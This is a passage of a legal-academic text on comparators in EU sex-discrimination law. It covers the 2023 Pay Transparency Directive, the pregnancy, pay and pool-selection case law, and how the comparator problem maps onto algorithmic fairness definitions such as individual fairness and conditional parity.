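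### What the 2023 directive changes

Article 19 of Directive 2023/970, the Pay Transparency Directive, has three paragraphs on comparators. The first covers workers whose pay conditions are set by a single source, and the second covers people who worked at a different time. These two paragraphs mostly codify *Lawrence* and *Macarthys*, although the second also seems to cover a successor, whom the Court did not discuss in *Macarthys*.

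The third paragraph goes further than *Macarthys* by allowing a claimant who has no real comparator to use "any other evidence", including statistics or a comparison with how a worker would be treated in a comparable situation. EU law arguably allowed this already, because Directive 2006/54 bans direct discrimination in pay and its definition includes the words "would be treated", but the new directive removes the doubt. The reason for the rule, according to recital 28, is that a claimant in a highly segregated labour market may find it nearly impossible to identify a comparator of the other sex.

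Care work is the obvious example. Women make up more than 90% of care workers, who are among the worst-paid fifth of employees, according to European Institute for Gender Equality figures cited by Vandenberg.

The directive does not say what job the imagined man does, and the choice of job could decide the case. A care home might, for example, employ 40 women as carers at €14 an hour and never have employed a man. If the hypothetical comparator is a male carer, the home will say that he would also get €14, which is probably true. If he does a different job of equal value, such as maintaining the building, the carers can argue that the home would have had to pay him €17 because technicians earn that elsewhere. The second reading fits the recital better, since the first would not improve the carers' position.

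The second reading also needs more evidence. Someone would have to score both jobs on the directive's four factors for equal value, and then show what this home would have paid a technician. The home will object that wages at other firms come from a different source. The claimants can answer that they are using those wages only as evidence of what their own employer would have paid. National courts will have to decide whether to accept that answer. Ontario's pay equity statute deals with a similar problem by letting some public-sector employers that have no men's jobs compare their women's jobs with women's jobs at another employer, where comparison with men has already corrected the pay.

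Other parts of the directive should make evidence easier to get. Workers can ask for average pay, broken down by sex, for people doing the same work or work of equal value. If an employer has not met its transparency duties, it must normally prove that it did not discriminate. An unexplained gap of at least 5% within a category of workers can lead to a joint assessment by the employer and workers' representatives. But Vandenberg notes that employers with fewer than 100 workers are exempt from reporting. In the care home, the figures would show no gap because there is no men's pay to average. The carers would depend on outside data, including the pay statistics that a national monitoring body must publish.

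Article 19 also offers little help to someone in Allonby's position. It keeps the single-source rule, and an agency that pays all its lecturers badly would presumably pay a hypothetical man badly too.

### How far the states have got

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 7 June 2026. By 18 September, only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had done so fully, according to Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026). Belgium, Estonia and Poland had done so in part.

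Trusaic's *EU Pay Transparency Directive*, a tracker run by a pay software company, listed the same five countries as the only ones with final legislation on 2 November. Greece's rules on remedies and proof had taken effect the day before. Denmark's bill was due to apply from March 2027, and the Dutch parliament had scheduled its debate for January. Other countries are delaying deliberately. Sweden suspended its work in March 2026 to seek a renegotiation, and an Estonian minister said the country would rather pay a fine than burden its businesses.

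The European Commission restated in July that it would enforce the directive (Davies, *Gender Pay Transparency Directive*, 2026). It had opened no formal proceedings by mid-September. Later that month it sent infringement letters on electricity, toys, human trafficking and other subjects, but not pay, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). In November the Commission was still criticising the delays in Germany and elsewhere, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Gehalt und Gleichheit*.

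The delay affects claimants differently depending on who employs them. The Treaty's rule on equal pay binds private employers directly, so a supermarket cashier in a country that has missed the deadline for transposing the directive can still use a real comparator, including a predecessor. But a directive can't by itself impose duties on a private employer, so the cashier can rely on Article 19 only by asking the court to interpret national law in line with it as far as possible. A nurse in a state hospital may be able to invoke a sufficiently clear provision of the directive directly, because the state can't benefit from its own failure to transpose it.

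### Pregnancy and the return of the sick man

These rules help claimants find or imagine a comparator, but in *Dekker* (C-177/88, 1990) the Court did not require one. Elisabeth Dekker applied to a Dutch youth training centre and told the selection committee that she was three months pregnant. The committee thought her the best candidate, but the centre refused to hire her because its insurer would not reimburse her sickness benefits during maternity leave, and it said it couldn't afford to pay both her benefits and a replacement.

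All the candidates for the job were women, so the centre could argue that it had not preferred a man. The Court held that the refusal was direct sex discrimination whether or not any men had applied, because only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy. The centre's financial loss did not justify the refusal.

British courts had often compared pregnant women with men who were off sick. In *Webb* (C-32/93, 1994), the Court of Justice rejected that comparison because pregnancy is not an illness.

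In *Hertz* (C-179/88, 1990), however, decided on the same day as *Dekker*, the Court returned to the comparison with a sick man for the period after maternity leave. Birthe Hertz worked part-time for the supermarket chain Aldi in Denmark. She had a difficult pregnancy, returned after her maternity leave, and then missed 100 working days in a year through illness caused by the pregnancy and birth, and Aldi dismissed her. The Court said that men and women are equally exposed to illness and that, once maternity leave is over, there is no reason to distinguish illness caused by pregnancy from any other. Aldi had discriminated only if it would have kept on a man with the same absences.

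The reasoning in the two judgments is hard to reconcile. Only women can have an illness caused by childbirth, so the argument in *Dekker* applies to *Hertz* as well. Some complications last for years, and without the Court's time limit an employer would carry the risk indefinitely. That is a practical reason for a limit, but it doesn't make a woman with such an illness comparable to a man who is ill.

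| What the employer does | With whom the Court compares the woman | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to hire her because she is pregnant (*Dekker*) | Nobody | Direct discrimination |
| Dismisses her during pregnancy for an illness it caused (*Brown*, C-394/96, 1998) | Nobody | Direct discrimination |
| Pays her less than full wages during maternity leave (*Gillespie*, C-342/93, 1996) | Nobody | Lawful, unless the pay is so low that it undermines the leave |
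| Dismisses her after the leave for illness caused by pregnancy (*Hertz*) | A man with the same absences | Lawful if the employer would have dismissed him too |

*Gillespie* shows that a claimant can also lose because she has no comparator. Seventeen women in Northern Ireland's health service wanted full pay during maternity leave. The Court held that their situation was not comparable to that of a man, or of a woman actually at work, so equal pay law did not entitle them to full wages. But some of their maternity pay depended on earlier earnings, and the employer had left out a backdated pay rise. The Court did make a comparison on that point, reasoning that each woman would have received the rise if she had not been pregnant. This in effect made her own non-pregnant self the comparator.

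### A mother who had not given birth

*Z* (C-363/12, 2014) showed the limits of *Dekker*. Z was an Irish teacher with healthy ovaries but no uterus. In 2010, a surrogate mother in California gave birth to Z and her husband's genetic child. Irish law gave paid leave to women who gave birth and to adoptive mothers, but had no provision for surrogacy. Z's employer offered her unpaid leave, and she alleged discrimination on grounds of sex and disability.

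For the sex claim, the Court considered three possible comparators. A father who had a child through surrogacy did not get paid leave either, so Z was treated no worse than a man. A woman who had given birth was not comparable, because Z had not been pregnant and the protection for pregnancy did not extend to her. As for adoptive mothers, the directive left member states free to decide whether to grant adoption leave, so the conditions for such leave fell outside it.

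The father, like the gay man in *Grant* and the late-marrying spouses in *Parris*, is a comparator who fared as badly as the claimant. Z's disability claim failed before the Court reached the question of a comparator. The Court defined disability as a limitation that hinders someone's participation in working life, and found that being unable to carry a child did not by itself stop Z from teaching.

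### Harassment

Harassment claims need no comparator either. In *Coleman* (C-303/06, 2008), a legal secretary who was the main carer of her disabled son claimed direct discrimination, alleging that her employer refused her the flexible hours it gave other parents. That claim needed parents of non-disabled children as comparators. She also claimed harassment, alleging that people at work had made insulting comments about her and her child. For that claim, it didn't matter how her employer spoke to other parents.

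Comparison may still help to show that the conduct relates to the protected ground. If a manager insults a worker without mentioning ethnic origin, the worker's best evidence may be that the manager is polite to everyone else. But comparison is only one kind of evidence, and a claimant who can prove a racist insult does not need it.

### The case against comparators

Some scholars want the law to treat discrimination in general more like harassment. Their objections to comparators apply to hypothetical ones as well as real ones.

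One objection to comparators is that they make the majority the norm. A claimant wins by showing that she is like someone without her characteristic and should therefore be treated the same. In *A typology of comparators and comparisons in EU equality law*, Dube calls this assimilationist, because it offers equality to people who resemble the majority and does little to change institutions that suit the majority. The Brussels intern who would not take off her headscarf could have had an internship on the same terms as her colleagues, with her head uncovered, but she wanted a workplace whose rules allowed for people like her.

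Neuvonen (2018), in *From a ‘Relative’ to a ‘Relational’ Equality*, argues that a test of whether two situations are relevantly similar reduces a claimant to the features she shares or doesn't share with somebody else. The test may leave out how people actually treat each other, as colleagues or as members of a society.

Relying on comparators also tends to disadvantage claimants with the fewest close counterparts. Suzanne Goldberg, an American law professor, argued in *Discrimination by Comparison* (2011) that courts had turned a useful device for spotting discrimination into a requirement for proving it. Many American courts insisted on a comparator who closely matched the claimant. Such a person may not exist when people change jobs often and do specialised work, and is even harder to find when the claimant's disadvantage comes from a combination of characteristics.

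The hypothetical comparator partly answers Goldberg, since EU law does not require a real one. But courts still need evidence of how the respondent treats others, and a firm with one translator and no written pay policy provides little of it.

The critics' other main complaint is that comparison looks neutral but hides a choice of values. Dube writes of an "objective veneer" over a commitment to formal equality. The cases support this to some extent, especially *Grant*. But the Court's fault in *Grant* was failing to explain its choice of comparator, and it did give an explanation in *MB*.

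American law has examples of discrimination proved without a close comparator. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), an accounting firm put off the partnership candidacy of Ann Hopkins, the only woman among 88 candidates that year. A partner advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely and wear make-up. The US Supreme Court treated such remarks as evidence that sex stereotypes had played a part in the decision. Hopkins didn't have to find an equally abrasive man whom the firm had promoted.

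### Deciding *Z* by context

Dube proposes a "dignitary harm assessment", in which the court would look at the past and present patterns of disadvantage behind the treatment and could presume discrimination from them, without comparing the claimant with another individual. Neuvonen would put more weight on whether the treatment affects the claimant's ability to relate to other members of society as an equal.

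In Z's case, a court using this approach would first consider how the refusal affected her, since she had a newborn child to look after and had to choose between her salary and staying at home. The court would then consider the reasons for the refusal. Leave rules have developed around women who give birth, with adoption added later, and women who can't carry a child have long been stigmatised for it. By refusing Z any paid leave, the state treated her as less of a mother than her colleagues. This could well be enough for a presumption of discrimination, and Ireland would then have had to justify its rule.

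Ireland could have argued that maternity leave is partly for recovering from birth, and that the woman who needed to recover was the surrogate in California. The surrogate is also part of the context. Some people regard commercial surrogacy as exploiting women, and a court that gave weight to that pattern of disadvantage might find that Ireland had good reason not to encourage commercial surrogacy. The proposal doesn't determine which of the two patterns should count for more.

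A court could also have reached Z's preferred result by comparison. If the purpose of paid leave is to let a parent care for a new child, an adoptive mother is a close comparator because, like Z, she hasn't given birth. But the directive did not govern adoption leave, and changing the test for comparability would not have extended it. A comparator-free approach would have helped Z more under sex discrimination law than under disability law, where she lost because she did not meet the definition of disability.

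### Canada's experience

Canada's Supreme Court has tried something close to what these critics want. Before that, it required a "mirror" comparator group, which matched the claimant in every relevant respect except the protected ground. In *Hodge* (2004), a woman had left her unmarried partner a few months before he died and was refused a survivor's pension. She compared herself with married women who had separated from their husbands and could still get the pension. The Court held that the proper comparators were divorced women, who could not get it, and rejected her claim.

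In *Withler v. Canada* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada stopped requiring claimants to identify a mirror group, one that matches them in every relevant respect except the protected ground. It said that the choice of group could decide a case before anyone had examined the disadvantage, and that someone affected on several grounds may have no exact match. A claimant now had to show a distinction based on a protected ground, and then show that it was discriminatory in its full context, for example because it perpetuated prejudice or relied on a stereotype.

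The claimants in *Withler* were widows of federal employees. The government paid survivors a lump sum of twice the employee's salary, but reduced it by 10% for each year the employee had lived past 65, or past 60 for members of the armed forces. The widow of a civil servant who died at 70 on a salary of $60,000 would have received $60,000 instead of $120,000.

The Court accepted that this was a distinction based on age, then looked at the whole benefits package. Survivors of older employees generally had a proper pension to live on, so the lump sum mainly covered the costs of the last illness and death. Survivors of younger employees had much smaller pensions and needed the lump sum as insurance. The Court ruled against the widows because the reduction matched those needs and did not reflect a stereotype about older people.

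The result does not show that the new test was worse for claimants, because a court using the purpose of the benefit to assess comparability would have considered much the same facts. *Moore v. British Columbia* (2012), a case under provincial human rights law, is better evidence of the effect the change can have. A school district had cut the support that a boy with severe dyslexia needed to learn to read. Lower courts had compared him with other pupils with special needs. The Supreme Court pointed out that a district could then abolish all its special needs programmes without discriminating. It asked instead whether he had real access to the education that the province offered every child, and he won.

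The Court's judges have since disagreed about how open the inquiry should be. In *Fraser* (2020), the Court found by six to three that a police pension scheme discriminated against women who had temporarily reduced their hours to care for children. Two dissenting judges complained that substantive equality had become so flexible that judges could use it to impose their own policies. In *Sharma* (2022), a five-to-four majority stressed that a claimant who challenges a neutral law must show a disproportionate impact compared with other groups. Comparison therefore regained some importance within about ten years, although the Court did not bring back the mirror group.

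### What comparison is still needed for

The usual reply to the critics is that finding a disadvantage also requires a comparison. Women who can't carry a child are disadvantaged only in relation to people who can, and nobody can relate "as an equal" without others to be equal to. Even in *Withler*, the court accepted that equality is comparative.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't defeat the proposals. A court can compare the position of a whole group in society without requiring the claimant to find a person who matches her. This would have helped Hodge, and it removes the temptation to pick a comparator who was treated just as badly.

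Predictability is a more serious problem. An employer can check whether two translators earn the same, but it's much harder to predict whether a court will think a pay decision continues a historical pattern. The narrow Canadian votes partly support this worry, though judges also divide under comparator tests, and few lawyers would have forecast *Grant* or *Parris*. A contextual test would probably be about as uncertain as a comparator test in hard cases, and more uncertain in easy ones, where comparison with a colleague doing the same job already gives a clear answer.

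Even a court that found discrimination without a comparator would usually need one for levelling up. Without a comparator, a judge can order an employer to stop harassing someone and can set an amount of compensation. But in pay and leave cases, the judge has to set a wage or a length of leave. If a court found that the care home's wages offended its workers' dignity, it would still have to decide whether the right rate was €15 or €17. If Z had won on context alone, the obvious measure of her leave would have been what Ireland gave adoptive mothers.

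## Comparing groups by numbers in indirect discrimination

Debra Allonby could challenge the teachers' pension scheme with statistics instead of an individual comparator. Many claims of indirect discrimination rely on statistics in this way. Someone then has to decide which people to count, known as the pool, and which proportions to compare. Either choice can determine the outcome even when nobody disputes the figures.

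### Those who qualify and those who don't

In *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (European Court of Justice, 1999, C-167/97), Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez had each lost a job in May 1991 after about 15 months. They wanted compensation for unfair dismissal, but British law protected only employees with two years' continuous service. Until 1985, one year had been enough at employers with 20 or more staff. The women argued that the two-year rule was indirect discrimination because fewer women than men could meet it.

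These are the figures for 1985, the year the rule began:

| | Men | Women | Women's percentage divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had two years' service | 77.4% | 68.9% | 0.89 |
| Did not have two years' service | 22.6% | 31.1% | 1.38 |

Defenders of the rule would cite the first row, where the difference looks fairly small because women were 89% as likely as men to qualify. The rule looks much worse in the second row, where women were 38% more likely than men to have no protection. The gap is 8.5 percentage points in both rows. Robin Allen, the barrister who wants courts to rebalance comparison and justification, represented the two women. According to *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, Ex Parte Seymour-Smith and Another*, he argued in the first English court that the essential comparison was between the women and men who could not comply.

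Neither the ratio of pass rates nor the ratio of failure rates works well for every rule. If a rule excludes 2% of women and 1% of men, women are twice as likely as men to be excluded but 99% as likely to qualify. If only 1% of women and 2% of men can meet a rule, women are half as likely to qualify but only 1.01 times as likely to fail. Each ratio exaggerates differences when the rates it compares are low and hides them when the rates are high.

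Comparing the total numbers of men and women left out by the rule would have been even worse. The British workforce was about 18.73 million, of whom 61% were men, and the rule left out roughly 2.6 million men and 2.3 million women. By this method, the rule seems to have been harder on men. The Court of Justice rejected the method because the totals depend on how many men and women have jobs.

### The Court's answer

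The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, asked how large a gap had to be to show indirect discrimination. The women's lawyers said anything more than a minimal difference should be enough if the statistics covered the whole workforce and showed a long-term pattern. The UK government wanted to require a markedly different impact. The European Commission proposed a test of statistical significance, which measures how easily chance alone could have produced a gap.

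Statistical significance is a good check on whether a gap is real, but it doesn't reliably show whether the gap is large enough to matter. The Commission's test would have been easy to meet in a workforce of 18.73 million, where even a tiny gap is statistically significant. In a firm with 20 men and 20 women, a gap of 8.5 percentage points amounts to fewer than two people and could easily be due to chance.

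The Court did not fully adopt any of the three proposals. It told national judges to work out the proportions of women and of men who can and cannot meet the rule, and to ask whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men can. It said the 1985 figures did not appear, "on the face of it", to show such a difference. It also said that "a lesser but persistent and relatively constant disparity" over a long period could be enough, but not how small the gap could be or how long it had to last. It left the national court to decide whether to judge the rule by the figures from 1985, when the government adopted it, or by later ones. Thompsons, a trade union law firm, complained in its note *European Court of Justice Decision in Seymour-Smith* that the Court had given "very little guidance".

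The courts that heard the case interpreted much the same statistics differently. The table draws on Wynn Davies for the Court of Appeal and on Personnel Today's *Sex-bias ruling not cut and dry, warn lawyers* (2000) for the House of Lords.

| Court | View of the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High Court, 1994 | The rule affected more women, but not disproportionately | The women lost |
| Court of Appeal, 1995 | Considerable and persistent from 1985 to 1991 | The women won |
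| Court of Justice, 1999 | Apparently not considerable in 1985, but persistence could matter | Back to the House of Lords |
| House of Lords, 2000 | Three of the five judges saw a slight but consistent gap | The women lost, because the government had justified the rule |

### Choosing the pool

In *Seymour-Smith* the pool was the whole British workforce, and the argument was about the size of the gap. In *CJ v Tesorería General de la Seguridad Social* (European Court of Justice, 2022, C-389/20), usually called *TGSS*, one possible pool had no gap and another had a very large one.

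CJ was a domestic worker in Spain. In 2019 she applied to pay unemployment contributions, and her employer agreed in writing to pay them too. The social security fund refused because Spanish law excluded domestic workers from unemployment protection.

| Pool | Women excluded | Men excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic workers only | 100% | 100% |
| All employees in the general social security scheme | 4.72% | 0.21% |

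The Court chose the larger pool, holding that a national court must count all workers subject to the legislation in which the difference in treatment originates. The scheme for domestic workers was part of the general scheme, and the exclusion helped determine who could get the general scheme's unemployment benefits.

A judge still has to decide which legislation that is. The exclusion was in an article that applied only to domestic workers, so Spain could have argued that this article was the source of the difference. The Court's reading is better, because otherwise a legislature could avoid any claim by writing a separate article for each group it wanted to exclude. The claim in *CHEZ* would have failed in the same way if the Court had compared the Roma district's residents only with one another.

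*TGSS* also shows that the Court gives more weight to the ratio of exclusion rates than to the ratio of inclusion rates. Women were about 95% as likely as men to be in work that carried unemployment protection, a smaller gap than in *Seymour-Smith*, where the figure was 89%. But they were about 22 times as likely to be excluded. The Court looked at the excluded workers and found a significantly greater proportion of women than men.

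Spain argued that domestic workers were not in a comparable situation to other employees, and cited *MB*, a case about a transgender woman's pension. The Court called the argument irrelevant because *MB* concerned direct discrimination. This confirms that the definition of indirect discrimination deliberately omits the words "comparable situation". A respondent can't defeat an indirect claim by showing that the two groups do different jobs, because the disadvantage often arises from that difference.

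The differences between domestic workers and others became relevant when Spain tried to justify the exclusion. Spain said that higher contributions would lead to job losses and encourage illegal work, and that inspectors could not easily check for fraud inside a private home. The Court accepted these aims but asked whether domestic workers differed meaningfully from workers who had protection. Spain protected gardeners and chauffeurs, who also work at a private employer's home, as well as farm workers and employees of cleaning companies, who have similar pay and skills. The Court therefore made much the same comparison as it would have in a direct discrimination claim, except that Spain had to show a difference, whereas in a direct claim CJ would have had to show that the groups were alike.

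### When most people on both sides are women

KfH, a German dialysis provider, paid a 30% overtime supplement only for hours beyond a full-time employee's normal hours. IK, a nurse, was contracted to work 15.4 hours a week, 40% of the full-time 38.5. In weekly terms, she had to work 23.1 extra hours before earning any supplement, while a full-time colleague earned it from the first extra hour.

In *KfH Kuratorium für Dialyse und Nierentransplantation* (European Court of Justice, 2024) (C-184/22 and C-185/22), the Court said that a rule favouring full-time staff over part-time staff can be indirect sex discrimination even if the full-time staff are not mostly male. Germany's Federal Labour Court had raised the question because women made up 84.74% of KfH's part-time staff and 68.20% of its full-time staff.

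KfH had more than 5,000 employees, of whom 76.96% were women and 52.78% worked part-time. It follows that about 58% of the women and 35% of the men worked part-time and were at a disadvantage. The Court mentioned the 35% figure for men and said the figure for women appeared considerably higher, but left the German court to check this.

Requiring the women to show that most full-timers were men would have led to absurd results at KfH, where men were 23% of the staff and full-timers were 47%. Even if every man had worked full-time, men would have made up only 49% of the full-timers. The women's claim would then have failed, even though the challenged rule would have disadvantaged more than two thirds of the women and none of the men.

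Looking only at the disadvantaged group would be just as misleading. If 77% of both the part-timers and the full-timers had been women, far more women than men would have worked part-time, but a woman would have been no more likely than a man to lose out. The Court instead calculates the percentage of each sex that is affected. The German labour law institute HSI (2024) summarises the judgment as holding that it is enough for part-timers to include significantly more women than men, which can't be quite right.

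The Federal Labour Court seems to have used a narrower pool when the case returned to it. According to SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals, the court considered the part-timers covered by the collective agreement, more than 90% of whom were women. That figure also means little without the percentage of women among all covered staff. Global Workplace Insider (2025) reports that the employee got the credit she had requested on her working time account, plus €250 in compensation. She had asked for a quarter's earnings in compensation.

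KfH could not justify the rule. It was supposed to discourage overtime, but it made extra hours cheaper when part-timers worked them, so managers had a reason to ask part-timers first.

The Court also said that the definition of indirect discrimination is qualitative. A national court must ask whether a rule is by its nature liable to put one sex at a particular disadvantage, and statistics are only one kind of evidence for that.

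### A height requirement with no figures

Maria-Eleni Kalliri was 1.68 metres tall when she applied to join the Greek police school's 2007 intake. The police returned her documents because the minimum height was 1.70 metres for both men and women.

In *Kalliri* (European Court of Justice, 2017, C-409/16), the Court took only two sentences to find that the height requirement disadvantaged women. It accepted the Greek court's finding that many more women than men are shorter than 1.70 metres, without citing any percentages. That finding is a headcount, the kind of evidence that was not sufficient in *Seymour-Smith*. A headcount is enough here because the population has roughly as many women as men, so a much larger number of short women also means a much larger percentage.

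The Court sensibly did not ask how tall the actual applicants were. Most women under 1.70 metres would have read the notice and not applied. Nearly all the women who did apply might therefore have been tall enough, and their figures would have made the rule look harmless.

Greece argued that police officers need physical strength. The Court replied that some police work, such as directing traffic, requires little strength, and that shorter people don't necessarily lack it. Greece could have tested candidates' fitness instead of their height. Until 2003 it had accepted women of 1.65 metres, which made it hard to argue that nobody below 1.70 metres could do the job.

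Statistics matter most when the difference between groups is not common knowledge, such as how long men and women tend to stay in a job. They matter less when the difference is well known, such as men being taller on average.

### Figures that reflect an existing inequality

An Austrian law withheld part of some large pensions from companies in which the state held a majority, and cancelled increases that the companies had promised. In *YS v NK* (European Court of Justice, 2020) (C-223/19), a former employee argued, among other things, that the law indirectly discriminated against men. *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (Kokott, 2020) also addresses this question.

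Large pensions usually follow large salaries, and men long held most of the best-paid jobs. If the law affects 20% of a company's male pensioners and 5% of its female pensioners, men are four times as likely to lose money, a ratio well above the 1.38 in *Seymour-Smith*. The definition protects "persons of one sex", so men can rely on it as well as women.

The ratio does not show whether a rule adds to an existing inequality or reduces it. In *TGSS*, women were over-represented in badly paid work, and the exclusion made them worse off. In *YS*, men were over-represented among people with large pensions, and the deduction reduced that advantage. Someone who thinks indirect discrimination law exists to remove barriers for disadvantaged groups will find the figures in *TGSS* much more troubling, while someone who thinks it protects both sexes equally from unexplained disparities will want a justification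 in both cases.

The results are consistent with either view. The International Bar Association's *Developments in Austrian and European case law on gender discrimination* reports that the Court held the Austrian law's aims were legitimate and could justify any indirect discrimination, subject to verification by the national court. The summary in *YS v NK AG* (2020) says only that such deductions are not necessarily discrimination. An employer could not safely conclude from this that rules which mainly burden men are exempt.

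### Contextual equality

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, find that EU law avoids strict statistical thresholds. How much disparity is too much depends largely on the type of harm, whether a minority is affected and whether the disparity reflects a systemic injustice. Judges also choose which groups to compare and which statistics to admit case by case. The paper calls this approach "contextual equality".

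The judgments that give figures support that finding. None of them contains a threshold, and two of the three obvious ways to set one would give the wrong answer in *TGSS*.

| | *Seymour-Smith* | *TGSS* | *KfH* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men at a disadvantage | 31.1% and 22.6% | 4.72% and 0.21% | About 58% and 35% |
| Ratio of those at a disadvantage | 1.38 | About 22 | About 1.66 |
| Ratio of those not at a disadvantage | 0.89 | 0.95 | About 0.64 |
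| Gap in percentage points | 8.5 | 4.5 | About 23 |
| The Court's view of the gap | Apparently too small | Large enough, if the figures are valid | Apparently large enough |

Under a rule of thumb that American federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. Spain could have kept excluding domestic workers under that test, or under one that required a gap of at least, say, five percentage points. Only the ratio of those at a disadvantage ranks the three cases consistently with the Court's conclusions, with a dividing line between 1.38 and 1.66. But three judgments are too few to establish a rule, and the Court's remark about persistent disparities means that even a ratio below 1.38 might sometimes be enough.

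Wachter and colleagues regard judicial flexibility as "both intentional and advantageous", and the cases support this view. Losing all unemployment protection is worse than losing an overtime supplement, so it makes sense to tolerate less disparity in the first case. With a fixed threshold, employers would also know how much disparity courts would accept. But Wachter and colleagues admit that flexibility can become "runaway subjectivity". It has produced contradictory tests across Europe, and it lets people who design decision systems choose the measure that makes their system look fairest, just as Britain could have reported only 0.89 and left out 1.38.

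Much of the uncertainty about statistical gaps falls on the people who write rules. Seymour-Smith's case took almost nine years from her dismissal to the House of Lords' decision, and an employer in 1991 could not have found out whether the gap was too large. A ruling about one country's agreement can also raise questions about agreements in other countries. In Denmark, according to the labour court Arbejdsretten, the parties to a collective agreement used part of their 2025 negotiations to discuss what *KfH* meant for them.

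An employer with a single doubtful rule often doesn't have to predict how a court will judge a gap between groups, because it has a good reason for the rule or can replace it. Greece could have used a fitness test, and KfH could have lowered the overtime threshold in proportion to each employee's contracted hours. This is much harder for someone who applies hundreds of criteria at once and has to decide which to examine first.

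Courts could give up some of this flexibility without losing much. Judges don't obviously need to choose how to present the figures, since a respondent can easily report the percentages of each sex affected and unaffected by a rule, along with the pool and the date. Wachter and colleagues similarly propose a standard set of statistics for automated decisions (conditional demographic disparity), which courts would remain free to interpret. The choice of pool is harder to standardise, but the Court's instruction to start from the scope of the legislation already narrows it.

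A number can also be a reason to investigate without deciding the case. Under the Pay Transparency Directive, a 5% pay gap can trigger a joint assessment, but it doesn't by itself prove discrimination, and a smaller gap doesn't rule it out.

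## Turning comparability into a similarity measure

The Court of Justice decides one dispute at a time, so it does not have to specify how large a difference in treatment must be to be unlawful. A bank that scores loan applications by computer has to decide in advance how much each difference between applicants matters, and then applies that decision to everyone.

Suppose the score is an applicant's yearly income in thousands of euros, minus half a point for each month of a career gap, and the bank approves anyone with at least 30 points. Someone who earns €30,000 and has no gap scores 30, and so does someone who earns €42,000 and has a 24-month gap. The bank has treated them as alike by counting each month out of work as equivalent to €500 less in yearly income, though its staff may never have thought of this as a judgement about comparability.

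Computer scientists have proposed definitions of fairness that make such judgements easier to see. Individual fairness, conditional parity and counterfactual fairness are the closest to the legal idea of a comparator. Each gives an exact answer only after somebody has chosen an element that the definition leaves open, and that choice involves the same kind of value judgement as the Court's choice of baseline.

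### Three loan applicants

The bank's rule gives these results for three applicants:

| | Sex | Income (thousand euros) | Career gap (months) | Score | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Woman | 30 | 24 | 18 | No |
| Ben | Man | 30 | 0 | 30 | Yes |
| Cleo | Woman | 24 | 24 | 12 | No |

Is Ana more like Ben or more like Cleo? A similarity measure, a formula that gives the distance between two people from their recorded features, can answer this. A simple one is

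d = w1 × |income difference| / 10 + w2 × |gap difference| / 12

Here d is the distance, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts. The weights w1 and w2 set how much the income and career gaps count.

With both weights at 1, Ana's distance is 0.6 from Cleo and 2 from Ben. Cleo is therefore the better comparator, and since the bank refused her too, its refusal of Ana does not appear discriminatory. With w2 at 0, Ana is still 0.6 from Cleo, but her distance from Ben is 0. Among the characteristics that still count, Ana and Ben differ only in sex, and Ben got the loan. If w1 stays at 1, the closest match changes from Cleo to Ben when w2 falls below 0.3.

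The divisors 10 and 12 look like units, but they also act as weights, since dividing the gap by 120 instead of 12 has the same effect as cutting w2 to a tenth of its value. The formula expresses deemed similarity as a number, and the right value of w2 is not in the applicants' files.

### Individual fairness

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined individual fairness in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). People who are similar for a particular task should get similar decisions, which the paper expresses as

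D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

In this formula, x and y are two people. M is the decision procedure, which gives each person a probability of each outcome. D is the distance between two people's probabilities, and d is the distance between the people themselves, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a loan decision, D is the difference between their chances of approval.

If w2 is 0, Ana and Ben are at distance 0 and must have the same chance of getting the loan. If w2 is 0.1, they are at distance 0.2, so if Ben is certain to get the loan, Ana must have at least an 80% chance. If w2 is 1, their distance is greater than 1. Two chances can't differ by more than 100 percentage points, so the condition no longer limits the bank, which can approve Ben, refuse Ana and still satisfy the definition.

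The condition covers only half of the EU's general principle of equal treatment. It limits how differently the bank may treat similar people, but it doesn't require it to treat different people differently. A bank that gave every applicant a 50% chance would comply whatever d was. Likewise, the nurse who uses a wheelchair and gets the same workstation as everyone else would have no complaint under this condition.

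In another respect, the formula is stricter than the law. With a cut-off of 30 points, an applicant who scores 30 gets a loan and one who scores 29.9 doesn't, even though the two may be almost identical. Individual fairness rules out this sharp cut-off if the two are close under d, which is one reason M gives probabilities. Courts, however, accept many cut-offs. In *Glatzel*, the Court let the legislature treat a lorry of just over 3.5 tonnes differently from a van just under that weight.

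The choice of d also determines how much approval rates may differ between groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* proves that its condition guarantees equal approval rates for two groups only if the groups are close under the Earthmover distance. This is the smallest average distance that members of one group must be moved to match the other. Suppose men and women have the same incomes, but each woman's gap is 12 months longer than a matching man's. If w2 is 0.1, approval rates may differ by at most 10 percentage points, but if w2 is 1, the bank may approve every man and no woman.

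Dwork and colleagues assume that somebody will supply the similarity measure d. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) raises the question of how to obtain it and mentions Christina Ilvento's proposal to use a human arbiter. An arbiter could be a sensible choice, but the measure would then depend on the arbiter's value judgement.

A panel of experts also could not assess every pair, since a thousand applicants make 499,500 of them. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) relaxes the condition by allowing a small tolerance, and notes that sampling cannot guarantee fairness under the metric for every pair.

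### Conditional parity

Conditional parity compares groups. It requires that

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, L = l) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, L = l)

P means probability, and the vertical line means "given that". Ŷ is the decision, with 1 for approval. A is the protected characteristic, and a and b are two of its values, such as woman and man. L stands for the features that may legitimately affect the decision, and l for their particular values, such as an income of 30. Among people with the same legitimate features, women and men must have the same approval rate.

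The value choice is what to include in L. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to a different bank, all with an income of 30:

| | Women approved | Men approved |
|---|---|---|
| No career gap | 32 of 40 (80%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| 24-month gap | 12 of 60 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
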